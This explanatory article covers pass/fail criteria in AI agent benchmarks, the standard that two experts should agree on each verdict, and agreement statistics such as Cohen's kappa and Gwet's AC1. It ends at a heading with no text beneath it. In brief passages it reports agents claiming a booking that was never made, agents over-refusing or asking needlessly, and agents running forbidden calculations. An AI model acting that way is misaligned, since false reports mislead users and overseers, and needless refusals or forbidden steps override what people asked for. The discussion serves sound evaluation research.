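# Expert agreement and pass/fail criteria in benchmarks for AI agents

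## How an agent benchmark turns a task into a pass or a fail

An AI agent is a system built around a language model. It pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, repeatedly acting, reading the result and deciding what to do next. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the international network of government AI evaluation bodies, defines agents similarly. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for such systems and a method of grading what they produce. Developers use the scores to compare models, and businesses and governments use them when deciding whether to adopt a system.

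Grading is the difficult part because an agent's task, unlike a multiple-choice question, can't always be graded against a single correct answer. An agent may produce a repaired program or a changed database, and several different results may be acceptable, so someone has to decide in advance which ones pass. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trace many of the faults they found in well-known agent benchmarks either to this step or to the set-up of the tasks.

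### One trial from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that books flights. A task has three parts: an instruction (book this customer a seat), an environment to work in (a copy of the airline's reservation system) and a success criterion. Each attempt is a trial. During a trial, the agent searches for flights, calls the booking tool and writes to the customer, while the benchmark's software records every step in a transcript.

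The outcome is the state at the end of the trial. Anthropic distinguishes it from the transcript because the two may not match. For example, the agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. A grader then passes or fails the trial by applying the pass/fail criterion, the rule that defines which outcomes count as success.

The score is normally the share of tasks the agent passes. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), most researchers calculate it from a single run per task. Some benchmarks use several trials per task, and Anthropic describes two ways of summarising them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. Both measures are calculated from the verdicts on individual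 trials, so errors in those verdicts affect both.

### An invented example: the customer file

In this invented example, an agent is given the instruction "Remove the duplicate customers from customers.csv and save the result." Its environment is a command line and a folder containing the file, which has eight rows.

| Row | Name | Email | Phone | In the agent's output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | ana@post.example | 555-0101 | yes |
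| 2 | Ana Ruiz | ana@post.example | 555-0101 | no |
| 3 | Ben Okafor | ben@post.example | 555-0102 | yes |
| 4 | Ben Okafor | ben@post.example | 555-0177 | yes |
| 5 | Chloe Martin | chloe@post.example | 555-0103 | yes |
| 6 | Chloe Martin | Chloe@post.example | 555-0103 | yes |
| 7 | Dev Patel | dev@post.example | 555-0104 | yes |
| 8 | Emma Lind | emma@post.example | 555-0105 | yes |

Rows 1 and 2 are identical. Rows 3 and 4 share an email address but have different phone numbers, and the addresses in rows 5 and 6 differ only in a capital letter. The last two customers appear once each.

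In this trial the agent opens the file and writes a short script that deletes any row that exactly repeats an earlier one. It saves the remaining seven rows under the same file name and ends with a message saying it has removed the duplicates. The outcome is the new customers.csv, while the message is part of the transcript. Whether the outcome should pass depends on what counts as a duplicate customer, which the instruction does not define.

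### What each kind of grader has to go on

Anthropic sorts graders into programs, models and people, which base their grades on different material. Many benchmarks combine them, for instance by requiring a pass from every grader or by setting a threshold for the weighted total of their scores.

A grading program checks only what its author wrote it to check. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives two standard examples. In SWE-bench, agents fix real bugs in open-source software, and the grader runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the repaired code behaves correctly. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its grader compares the final database with a reference copy. For the customer file, a program might count the rows or compare them with a stored answer. The agent's closing message would not affect the result unless the program's author added a check for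 it.

A major advantage of grading with a program is repeatability. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents inside a networked game engine, a submission passes only if the project builds and every hidden test succeeds. The benchmark's developers regraded all 1,210 submissions and got the same verdict every time. But a fixed rule may not capture the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, a point *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes about SWE-bench, τ-bench and OSWorld (a benchmark of ordinary computer use). For GameEngineBench, two experts also compared 195 graded submissions with the written specification. The review upheld every verdict, though the experts disagreed in three cases, partly because the specification was ambiguous.

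A model grader is a language model that judges a trial from material it is given, and the amount of material varies a good deal. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) built benchmarks from code changes that engineers at Meta had already merged. Its grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compares the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) with the engineers' patch and gives a score from 0 to 100. A threshold between 60 and 80, depending on the benchmark, converts the score into a pass or a fail.

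The threshold is therefore part of the criterion, and moving it changes the results. On two of these benchmarks, the best model passed so many tasks that the scores left little room to tell models apart, so the automated system that builds the benchmarks raised the threshold from 60 to 75. In one case, it first applied the new threshold to stored scores, which lowered pass rates without any agent doing new work.

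*sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can work like senior engineers. Its grader, GPT-6 Sol, reads the transcript, the agent's changes, the output of the automated checks and a list of criteria. It can also run the code or open the application in a browser. For each criterion, it returns pass, partial or fail, with a reason that cites evidence. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for BankerToolBench, a set of 100 assignments for junior investment bankers that take a banker five hours each on average. BankerToolBench's grader marks each line of a rubric, a written list of criteria, as met or unmet.

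Human graders also rely on what the organisers show them. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, a human labeller judged trials from screenshots, a log of the agent's actions and a log of its web requests, without seeing either automated grader's verdict. Shahidi and colleagues asked three engineering experts to review verdicts and showed them the task, both patches and the model grader's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning probably speeds up the review, but it also makes raters easier to persuade that the verdict is right.

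*Back to Basics* is unusual in applying all three kinds of grader to the same trials. The labeller judged 120 of them, a sample deliberately chosen to include many on which the program and the model disagreed. After correcting for that selection, the model matched the person on 92.2% of task outcomes and the program on 88.9%. The margins of error overlap widely, so these figures do not show that the model was the better grader. In most of the disputed trials in the sample, one automated grader had failed work that the person accepted. The person agreed with the pass in 34 of the 36 trials that only the model passed, and in 19 of the 24 that only the program passed.

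Anthropic recommends grading with programs wherever they are adequate, with models where the task needs more flexibility, and with people mainly to check the other two. This seems sensible given the costs, but NAAIMES warns that automating grading can shift a benchmark toward abilities that a machine can easily score and away from the ones its makers care about.

### Where the criterion sits

Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 widely used agent benchmarks and proposed two conditions that a trustworthy result has to meet. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets. Outcome validity requires that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has done the task. Put together, they form a chain:

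the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent succeeds at the task ⇔ the grader gives a pass

Task validity and outcome validity can each fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested, or when an obstacle stops a capable agent from succeeding. Zhu and colleagues cite the example of WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks whose own websites limited how many requests an agent could make. Outcome validity fails when work passes without meeting the task as stated, or when work that meets it is failed. Earlier research that they cite found that the unit tests passed faulty patches on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench.

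The pass/fail criterion belongs in the middle of the chain, where it defines what "succeeds at the task" means. Both conditions depend on this definition, because without it nobody can tell whether success requires the ability or whether the verdicts accurately reflect success.

The airline section of τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader gives a pass if the database ends up unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% that Zhu and colleagues report for an agent running on GPT-4o. They present this flaw as a failure of task validity, but in their list of findings they connect it to checks for outcome validity.

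Either description can be defended, depending on how success is defined. If success means an unchanged database, the verdicts are correct, but the tasks are poor tests of whether an agent understands ticketing rules. If success means recognising that the rules forbid the change and refusing the request, the tasks are reasonable, but some of the grader's passes are wrong.

An agent can also fail a task with a solution that some people would consider better than the expected one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Anthropic regards this as the better solution, but an airline might prefer the outcome that the criterion required.

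### Why the same agent's score moves

If an agent scores 60% on a benchmark and a revised version scores 63%, the revision may be better, but the difference can also come from the agent's inconsistency, the choice of tasks, or the pass/fail verdicts.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent rarely takes exactly the same steps twice. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one mid-range model five times on a coding benchmark with 32 test points. The model passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* analyzes ten runs each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified and concludes that a rise from 31% to 33% between single runs can easily be luck.

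The tasks, for their part, are a sample of all the tasks that the benchmark's makers could have written. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, accordingly separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate of the second has to carry more uncertainty. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula that covers both the agent's inconsistency and the sampling of tasks. With *n* tasks and *T* trials of each,

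variance of the score = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nT*)

where *B* is the variance between tasks, since some are harder than others, and *W* is the variance between trials of the same task. Extra trials shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. If *B* is five times *W*, for example, 400 trials spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 trials spread over ten.

This formula has no separate term for wrong verdicts, though Mustahsan and colleagues name ambiguous task specifications as a source of variance and add that benchmarks rarely quantify it. Some of the error is ordinary noise, as when a model grader gives the same trial different verdicts. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of tool use with images, had a model grade the same recorded trials three times. For two agents, the scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points, about as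 much as they varied across reruns of the agents themselves. This kind of error averages out with repetition.

Repeating the grading does not help when a grader makes the same mistake every time, and the evidence from Meta suggests that such mistakes matter. On two further benchmarks from the same system, Shahidi and colleagues found that up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs, but repetition accounted for almost none of the variation in scores. Differences between tasks accounted for 65–73% of the variation, and differences between graders for 11–24%. As a grader, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 did but scored them about 11.5 points higher.

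Their expert review of verdicts on the five main benchmarks points to one cause. The experts rated 40 of 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails, on tasks whose description left out details that the engineers' patch contained, such as the permitted values of a field. The sample is small, and only one expert rated each task. Still, an agent cannot work out a detail that appears nowhere in its instructions or its environment, so it would tend to fail such a task repeatedly. The formula would count the grader's mistake under *B*, as if the task were hard, and further trials would only estimate the wrong score more precisely.

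## The standard that two experts should reach the same verdict

Anthropic's engineering guide sets a standard that would probably have caught the flawed tasks at Meta. In a good task, "two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict." Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the task themselves, and advises refining it if they couldn't. The guide dates from 9 January 2026, according to its Japanese translation, Anthropic's *AI エージェントの eval を解きほぐす* (2026).

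Asking whether two experts would reach the same verdict reveals different faults from asking whether they could pass the task themselves. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent had to write a script. The instructions didn't specify where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. Two experts who knew about the tests would agree that a script saved elsewhere fails, but neither could be sure of passing with only the instructions.

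Anthropic justifies the standard by saying that ambiguity in a task becomes noise in the metric. Graders who interpret a task differently from one another do add noise, but a grader that repeats the same mistake, as happened at Meta, adds a consistent error. Anthropic also accounts for repeated mistakes. When a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic considers a broken task the most likely explanation.

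People worried about inconsistent marking long before AI agents existed. Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927) has a section on "the objectivity or reliability of scoring". Chance's *The Grabovsky Curve* recounts that essay raters kept disagreeing despite intensive training, and offers this as an explanation for the popularity of multiple-choice questions. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Makers of AI datasets also use independent raters. Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) describes how three annotators judged each candidate task's clarity and tests for SWE-bench Verified.

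In its version of the standard, Anthropic treats disagreement between experts as a defect in the task, whereas people who train essay raters treat it as a problem with the raters. Anthropic's approach makes sense for a task with a definite result, but less so for professional work on which good experts legitimately differ.

### Who judges, and what they see

Benchmark makers define expertise in different ways. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents inside a simulated company, used experts who all had at least ten years of relevant experience. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work in eight professions, had reviewers record how well they knew the work in each task, and they were familiar or very familiar with it in 98.9% of 1,011 assessments. Asking about each task seems better suited to the standard, since someone with a long career in accounting may never have done the particular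 reconciliation in the task.

In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on the experience of Terminal-Bench contributors to propose a stricter standard, that a reviewer should be able to solve the task and should have built a benchmark task before. Randomly assigned reviewers in an earlier round of Terminal-Bench were good at tidying tasks but could miss that the underlying idea was broken. Domain experts are good at finding problems, but they can rarely certify a task as correct, because that also requires anticipating the many legitimate ways an agent might reach the answer.

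A maintainer of a code repository and an equally skilled outsider could also disagree about whether a task is clear, because the maintainer knows the repository's conventions. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, counted unclear or unfairly tested tasks in SWE-bench Verified and noted that a judge who relied more on each repository's conventions might count fewer. If the agent receives only what an outsider would, the outsider is probably the better judge of whether the task is clear.

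"Independently" rules out other influences on the experts' verdicts as well as conferring. In *WorkWorlds*, nobody reviewed their own work, and the experts' pay did not depend on the results. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific images and other laboratory material, a second expert answers each question without seeing the author's answer. The review by Shahidi and colleagues meets neither half of the standard, because it used only one rater per task and that rater could see the grader's reasoning.

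*VIALS* keeps a task if the experts' answers agree or if the experts reach consensus in a later review. The review can preserve a good task on which an expert made a mistake, but it can also let a vague one through, because by then the experts may have told each other what the question was supposed to mean.

The faults that experts can find depend on what they are given. If they have only the instruction and the environment, they can attempt the task. Two annotators did this for every task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, and checked whether the environment contained what they needed. This is the most direct way to answer Anthropic's companion question, but it is slow, since the benchmark has 108 tasks and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

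Experts need only the instruction and a finished outcome to give their verdicts. If they also see the tests or a reference solution, they can spot requirements missing from the instruction, but their agreement means less because both may be copying the answer from the tests. Collecting the verdicts before revealing the tests prevents this copying and still lets the experts spot missing requirements.

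Other benchmarks have experts review the tasks without judging any agent's work. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a collection of 138 real-world tasks, all four members of a panel had to approve each task, and any objection sent it back for revision. *OfficeTown*'s 71 experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split rubric criteria. Reviews like these improve tasks, but they don't establish that two people would give the same verdict. Two experts could both approve the criterion "the file contains no duplicate customers" and then disagree about whether Ben Okafor is duplicated in the invented customer file, where his two rows have the same email address but different phone numbers.

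### How many outcomes the experts must judge

Suppose one expert counts only exact copies as duplicates, while another counts any rows that share an email address. Both will fail an untouched file with all eight rows and an empty file, but they will disagree about the seven-row file from the earlier example. Experts can therefore agree perfectly on a vague task if they judge only a handful of obviously bad outcomes.

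If two experts would disagree on a share *d* of all the outcomes that agents produce, the chance that *n* randomly drawn outcomes reveal no disagreement is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

When *d* is 10%, reviewing ten outcomes has about a 35% chance of finding no disagreement, and it takes 29 outcomes to bring that chance below 5%. Few benchmark makers can have two experts review 29 outcomes for every task. Deliberately choosing borderline outcomes finds disagreements faster, but the agreement rate on such a sample will usually be lower than on ordinary trials and shouldn't be reported as the rate for ordinary trials.

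Bercovich proposes a stronger form of the standard, as a rough guide. If two experts read the task description and each write a program to check the result, any work that passes one program should pass the other. Comparing verdicts tests whether the experts agree on the outcomes at hand, while Bercovich's version requires them to accept exactly the same set of possible outcomes. Nobody can check every possible outcome, but a benchmark maker could run both programs on a collection of agents' results and examine any result that only one program accepts.

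### A procedure for applying the standard

These practices can be combined into a procedure that a benchmark maker could run before release:

1. Collect outcomes from weak and strong agents, and add some that sit close to the line between pass and fail.
2. Give two experts the instruction, the environment and the outcomes. Withhold the agent's name, the grader's verdict and the other expert's verdict.
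3. Have each expert record a pass or a fail with a short reason, and allow "cannot tell".
4. Compare the verdicts and trace every disagreement to its cause.
5. Rewrite the instruction or the criterion where the wording was at fault, and change the grader to match.
6. Repeat with new experts and new outcomes.

Step 4 takes the most judgement, because the remedy depends on why the experts disagreed. The task may need no change if one expert overlooked a column, but it does need changing if the two read "duplicate" differently. Bercovich describes a common deadlock in which a reviewer calls a task underspecified and its author replies that the missing detail is standard in the field. He suggests requiring the author to cite an authoritative source. He also recommends adding the disputed detail to the instruction and running the agents again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, it was mostly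 testing whether the agent knew one fact.

Step 6 needs new people because the first pair now knows what the author meant and will read the revised wording with that in mind. Teams are also most likely to skip this step. *OfficeTown* adapted its tasks and rubrics further after the expert review without another human review, so the experts' approval doesn't fully cover the final wording.

### Why agreement is not enough

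Disagreement between experts puts a limit on any grader. When they split on an outcome, a single pass or fail must contradict one of them. If they disagree on a share *d* of outcomes, and the grader disagrees with them on shares *e*₁ and *e*₂, then

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*

If two experts split on 20% of outcomes, even the best possible grader contradicts them 10% of the time on average. Agreement between experts is therefore necessary for a grader to match both of them, but it isn't sufficient, since two experts who always agree can both be wrong or both disagree with the grader. The testing organisation ETS (2010) makes the equivalent point about exams with the example of height, which examiners can measure very reliably but which indicates little about how well someone writes.

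Anthropic gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the instructions for some of its tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Two experts reading those instructions would presumably pass an agent that reached the score exactly, but the grader would fail it.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tests agents on industrial quality-control analyses. At certain points in each analysis, the data determine whether the next step is allowed (a "go") or not (a "no-go"). Under one rule, a measuring instrument may account for at most 30% of the variation in a measurement study and must distinguish at least five categories. If it fails either test, the agent shouldn't draw conclusions that depend on the instrument's readings.

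Peng and colleagues asked three certified practitioners to review agents' work at 30 such checkpoints without seeing one another's judgements. All three agreed at 26 checkpoints on whether the data permitted the next step, and the majority verdict matched the benchmark's label at 25. The majority therefore differed from the label at five checkpoints, but the experts were split at only four, so at least one label contradicted a unanimous verdict.

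In two of the four splits, the experts disagreed about whether an agent could keep exploring the data as long as it drew no conclusions. The third was about whether a check of an instrument's diameter readings also covered wall thickness, and the fourth arose because two control charts of the same process gave conflicting signals. The experts agreed less often on whether the agent had behaved acceptably, and were unanimous at 21 checkpoints. At six checkpoints, the grading program marked the agent wrong but at least two experts found its conduct acceptable. After this study, Peng and colleagues changed the program, for example to accept a legitimate alternative statistical test.

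They then froze the program and ran a second study on 60 new checkpoints, 40 no-go and 20 go. The expert majority rejected the benchmark's label on one no-go checkpoint and four go checkpoints. In three of those four go checkpoints, the experts objected to what the agent had done with the data. One agent, for example, had data that allowed it to continue but had reported the best settings for a process at twice their true values. The label covered only whether the data allowed the next step, while the experts saw the agent's whole report, so the label and the experts' verdicts were partly about different things.

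In the fourth case, the benchmark's rule counted only points outside the control limits, but the experts saw a trend within them. Two experts rejected the no-go label because the instrument distinguished 4.82 categories instead of the required five, a shortfall they considered too small to block the analysis. The third expert left the question undecided.

Siding with the experts in every such case would be a mistake. Peng and colleagues also examined a private archive of 155 industrial projects and found that only 16 of 63 instrument studies had applied the five-category rule. A panel drawn from ordinary practice might agree unanimously to skip the check, even though the published standards require it. Peng and colleagues therefore say that agreement alone is not enough to show that a shared judgement follows the correct rule. The authoritative source that Bercovich demands would provide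 some of the additional evidence, but it couldn't establish whether 4.82 is close enough.

In the second study, the agents' score depended heavily on the pass/fail criterion, even though the experts confirmed 39 of the 40 no-go labels. If running any forbidden calculation counts as a failure, the agents made the right decision at an estimated 17% of no-go checkpoints. The figure rises to 50% when the experts judge the decision itself, because some agents ran the calculation but then withheld the result or used an acceptable alternative. Both criteria are defensible, but the first measures whether an agent refrains from a step, and the second measures whether its report can be relied on.

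Agreement among model graders calls for the same caution. Peng and colleagues gave three language models the reviewers' questionnaire, and all three agreed on whether a report had acted on invalid evidence in 34 of 60 cases. Their answer matched the expert majority in 88% of those 34 cases, so in about one in eight, all three models differed from the expert majority in the same way.

### Vague requests and definite criteria

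A more basic objection is that people rarely write requests that pass the two-expert test. Brand and Denain call SWE-bench Verified a "somewhat biased subset" of real coding, because its makers kept issues with clear descriptions and well-defined solutions. The screening removed some issues that an engineer might have solved with more context. Real requests often leave gaps that engineers fill with intuition and experience, so a high score on clear tasks may overstate how useful an agent would be at work.

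Vagueness alone doesn't make a task realistic, although the objection has merit. Bercovich describes task writers who start with a prompt that agents can handle and delete words until the agents fail. The resulting task is harder only because the agent has to guess something a colleague could have told it.

The request can also stay vague if the pass criterion is definite, because the standard applies to the verdict. For the customer file, the instruction could remain "Remove the duplicate customers" while the criterion becomes "passes only if the agent asks which records to keep before deleting any". Two experts could apply that rule consistently even if they would have cleaned the file differently.

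*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks, where the tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. In one version, the agent has what it needs and should act. In the other, a problem such as a missing parameter, an ambiguous action or conflicting evidence makes acting unjustified, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

For tasks that change something in the environment, a program checks the agent's tool calls for the critical action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and a language model judges whether the final reply is a refusal or a request for clarification. The agent passes the "don't act" version only if it did not take the action and its reply refused or asked for clarification. It fails if it stops silently, or if it deletes the file and expresses doubts afterwards. For tasks that only call for information,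 the language model's judgement alone determines the result.

Scoring the tasks in pairs prevents an agent from doing well by always asking. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability *p* passes both versions with probability at most *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 25%. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero. The best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Three annotators separately rated 94%, 96% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

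*AgentAbstain* gives the same credit for refusing as for asking a useful question, and the trial ends there, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would use the answer well. Experts can also disagree about the criterion. For the customer file, one might require the agent to ask before deleting anything, while another might accept an agent that deletes the exact copy and then asks about the rest. The criterion would need the same blind comparison as any other.

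A harder problem is that the agent may not know that asking or stopping counts as success. Anthropic says that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, but telling the agent to ask would give away the answer. In *DMAIC-Bench*, when Peng and colleagues added a note that a justified stop counts as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on no-go decisions rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on go decisions fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% on no-go decisions. For Astra, at least, the low score without the note partly reflected how it interpreted the assignment. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one of their original instructions even required quantities that the correct route forbids, so some agents marked wrong for continuing were following the instruction.

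## Measuring agreement between graders

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is raw agreement, the share of outcomes on which they independently gave the same verdict. If they match on 66 of 72 outcomes, raw agreement is 91.7%. However, raw agreement can be high even when the experts agree mostly by chance.

If two experts each pass a random 95% of outcomes without looking at the work, both will pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the outcomes and both will fail another 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. Artstein and Poesio use these proportions in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, to show that 90% observed agreement can be worse than chance. Agent benchmarks have this problem when they are new and nearly every trial fails, and later when nearly every trial passes.

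Chance agreement also depends on the number of possible verdicts. Two people guessing evenly between pass and fail agree half the time, but if they can also choose "partial", they agree only a third of the time. In a medical example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a university teaching page, panel members judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of them agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If each member had called 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would have produced 68% agreement. A reader would need to know how often they said "appropriate" to tell whether 82.5% is much better than chance.

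### Correcting for chance

Jacob Cohen's solution, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), was to divide the agreement that raters reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what the raters would reach if each kept the same pass rate but handed out the verdicts at random. If one expert passes a share *a* of the outcomes and the other a share *b*,

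expected agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Kappa is 1 when the experts always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, handles three or more raters by counting the pairs who agree. Three experts who split two to one on an outcome form three pairs, of which one agrees, so the outcome scores one third. The observed agreement is the average of these scores across all outcomes. In DMAIC-Bench, three practitioners were unanimous at 26 of 30 checkpoints, or 86.7%. If each of the other four was a two-to-one split, the pairwise agreement was 91.1%. Papers that report "agreement" for a panel should therefore specify whether the figure is unanimous or pairwise agreement.

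Fleiss calculated expected agreement by pooling all the raters' verdicts into one pass rate *p* and using *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Artstein and Poesio point out that his coefficient therefore extends the older Scott's pi, despite being called kappa. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own pass rate, so when one expert is stricter than the other, it counts part of the resulting disagreement as expected and comes out slightly higher. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling for testing whether other raters could reproduce the verdicts, which is usually what a benchmark maker wants to know. In practice, the two figures rarely differ by much.

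Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For plain pass/fail verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, but it also works when some ratings are missing, as when each expert has time to grade only part of the sample. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. With verdicts of pass, partial and fail, a benchmark maker might set the distance between pass and fail at 1 and between pass and partial at 0.5. The choice of distances changes the result, so a paper has to report them. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa works similarly.

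These options can hide the problems a benchmark maker is looking for. If experts may answer "cannot tell" and the analyst treats those answers as missing, alpha leaves out some of the best evidence that a task is vague. Weighting can hide disagreement when a benchmark uses a threshold to convert graded scores into passes and fails. Two experts who give 74 and 76 nearly agree on the scale, but with a pass threshold of 75 they reach opposite verdicts. In that case, the paper should report a coefficient for the final verdicts, whatever else it reports about the scores.

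### One set of judgements, two very different figures

Two reviewers checked the 72 criteria in *WorkWorlds*, a benchmark set in a simulated company, before the agents were run. For each criterion, they judged whether the files and records visible to the employee contained enough evidence to meet it. Although they were judging the tasks rather than an agent's work, agreement is calculated the same way as for passes and fails. Reviewer 1 found enough evidence for 67 criteria and Reviewer 2 for 69, and they agreed on 66, which is enough information to fill in the full two-by-two table of their judgments.

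| | Reviewer 2: enough | Reviewer 2: not enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: enough | 65 | 2 | 67 |
| Reviewer 1: not enough | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 69 | 3 | 72 |

The observed agreement is (65 + 1)/72 = 91.7%. The expected agreement is

(67/72 × 69/72) + (5/72 × 3/72) = 89.5%

and so

κ = (0.917 − 0.895) / (1 − 0.895) = 0.21

Chance alone would produce agreement on about 64.4 of the 72 criteria, so the reviewers could exceed chance by at most 7.6. They agreed on 66, which is about 1.6 more than expected by chance.

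*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) called this pattern a paradox. The statistician Kilem Gwet attributes it to the way kappa estimates chance agreement. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that guessing affects only some verdicts, in an unknown proportion. His coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of Cohen's formula but estimates how often raters guess.

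Gwet reasons that verdicts split evenly between two categories are what guessing would produce, whereas verdicts that nearly all fall in one category suggest that little guessing took place. He therefore estimates the probability of a guess as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of "enough" verdicts. This is 1 when *p* is one half and falls towards 0 at either extreme. Since a guess between two categories produces agreement half the time,

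expected agreement for AC1 = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the 72 criteria, *p* is 136/144, or 94.4%. The estimated probability of a guess is then 21%, the expected agreement is 10.5%, and

AC1 = (0.917 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105) = 0.91

| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Value for the 72 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 89.5% | 0.21 |
| Fleiss' kappa (Scott's pi) | 89.5% | 0.21 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 89.4% | 0.21 |
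| Gwet's AC1 | 10.5% | 0.91 |

All four values are correct calculations from the same counts. Kappa measures how well the reviewers told sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence, compared with two people who gave the same number of each verdict at random. AC1 estimates the share of criteria on which the reviewers agreed, after setting aside agreements that Gwet attributes to guessing.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. They argue that when one verdict is very common, raters can agree often and be right often without distinguishing between the categories, so what matters is whether they agree on the rare verdict. They show that in such cases kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare verdicts that the other rater also gave. Reviewer 1 found five criteria lacking and Reviewer 2 found three, but only one criterion was the same.

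By contrast, Gwet's own example favours AC1. Two raters classify 125 people as having or not having a trait. They agree that 118 have it, disagree on seven, and never agree that anyone lacks it. Raw agreement is 94.4%, Scott's pi is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the negative value counterintuitive. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) also favour AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, after comparing agreement statistics on ratings of 57 clinical trials.

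AC1 has a serious weakness, however, because a high value on skewed verdicts can't show that the raters examined the material. If the *WorkWorlds* reviewers had handed out their 67 and 69 "enough" verdicts at random, their AC1 would still have been about 0.88, barely below their actual 0.91. Gwet supports AC1 with simulations in which kappa came out between 32% and 60% too low, depending on how often the raters guessed, and AC1 at most about 2% too low. But those simulations share AC1's assumption that raters either know the correct answer or toss a fair coin, so they don't test how AC1 performs with reviewers who habitually say "enough" when unsure.

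One drawback of kappa is that it depends on the mix of outcomes as well as on the raters. Suppose two experts each judge 95% of outcomes correctly, whether the work is good or bad, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of outcomes regardless of how many deserve to pass. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when half the outcomes deserve to pass, 0.45 when 95% do and 0.14 when 99% do. As agents improve and more outcomes pass, kappa can therefore fall even though the experts judge just as accurately.

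In *WorkWorlds*, experts also checked 240 of the model grader's verdicts on agents' work and agreed with 93.8% of them, only slightly more than the two reviewers agreed with each other. But kappa was 0.85, because the agents' work included many passes and many fails. The published agreement and kappa imply that about 58% agreement would be expected by chance.

For a benchmark that nearly every agent passes, kappa seems the more relevant figure, since the few fails distinguish one agent from another. But 72 criteria with so few negative verdicts are not enough to measure it well. If the reviewers had both rejected one of the criteria they split on, kappa would have been 0.41. If they had both accepted the one criterion they both rejected, it would have been −0.04. *WorkWorlds* calls its kappa unstable for this reason and reports AC1 beside it.

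They also compared the passages that the two reviewers had cited as evidence. The overlap (passages both cited divided by passages either cited) averaged 0.77, so the reviewers mostly relied on the same material. An adjudicator then examined the six disputed criteria and the one that both reviewers had rejected. The adjudicator found a real gap in the evidence only for the criterion both had rejected, so the six disputes were false alarms by one reviewer or the other, which no agreement coefficient could have shown.

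### What "substantial" means

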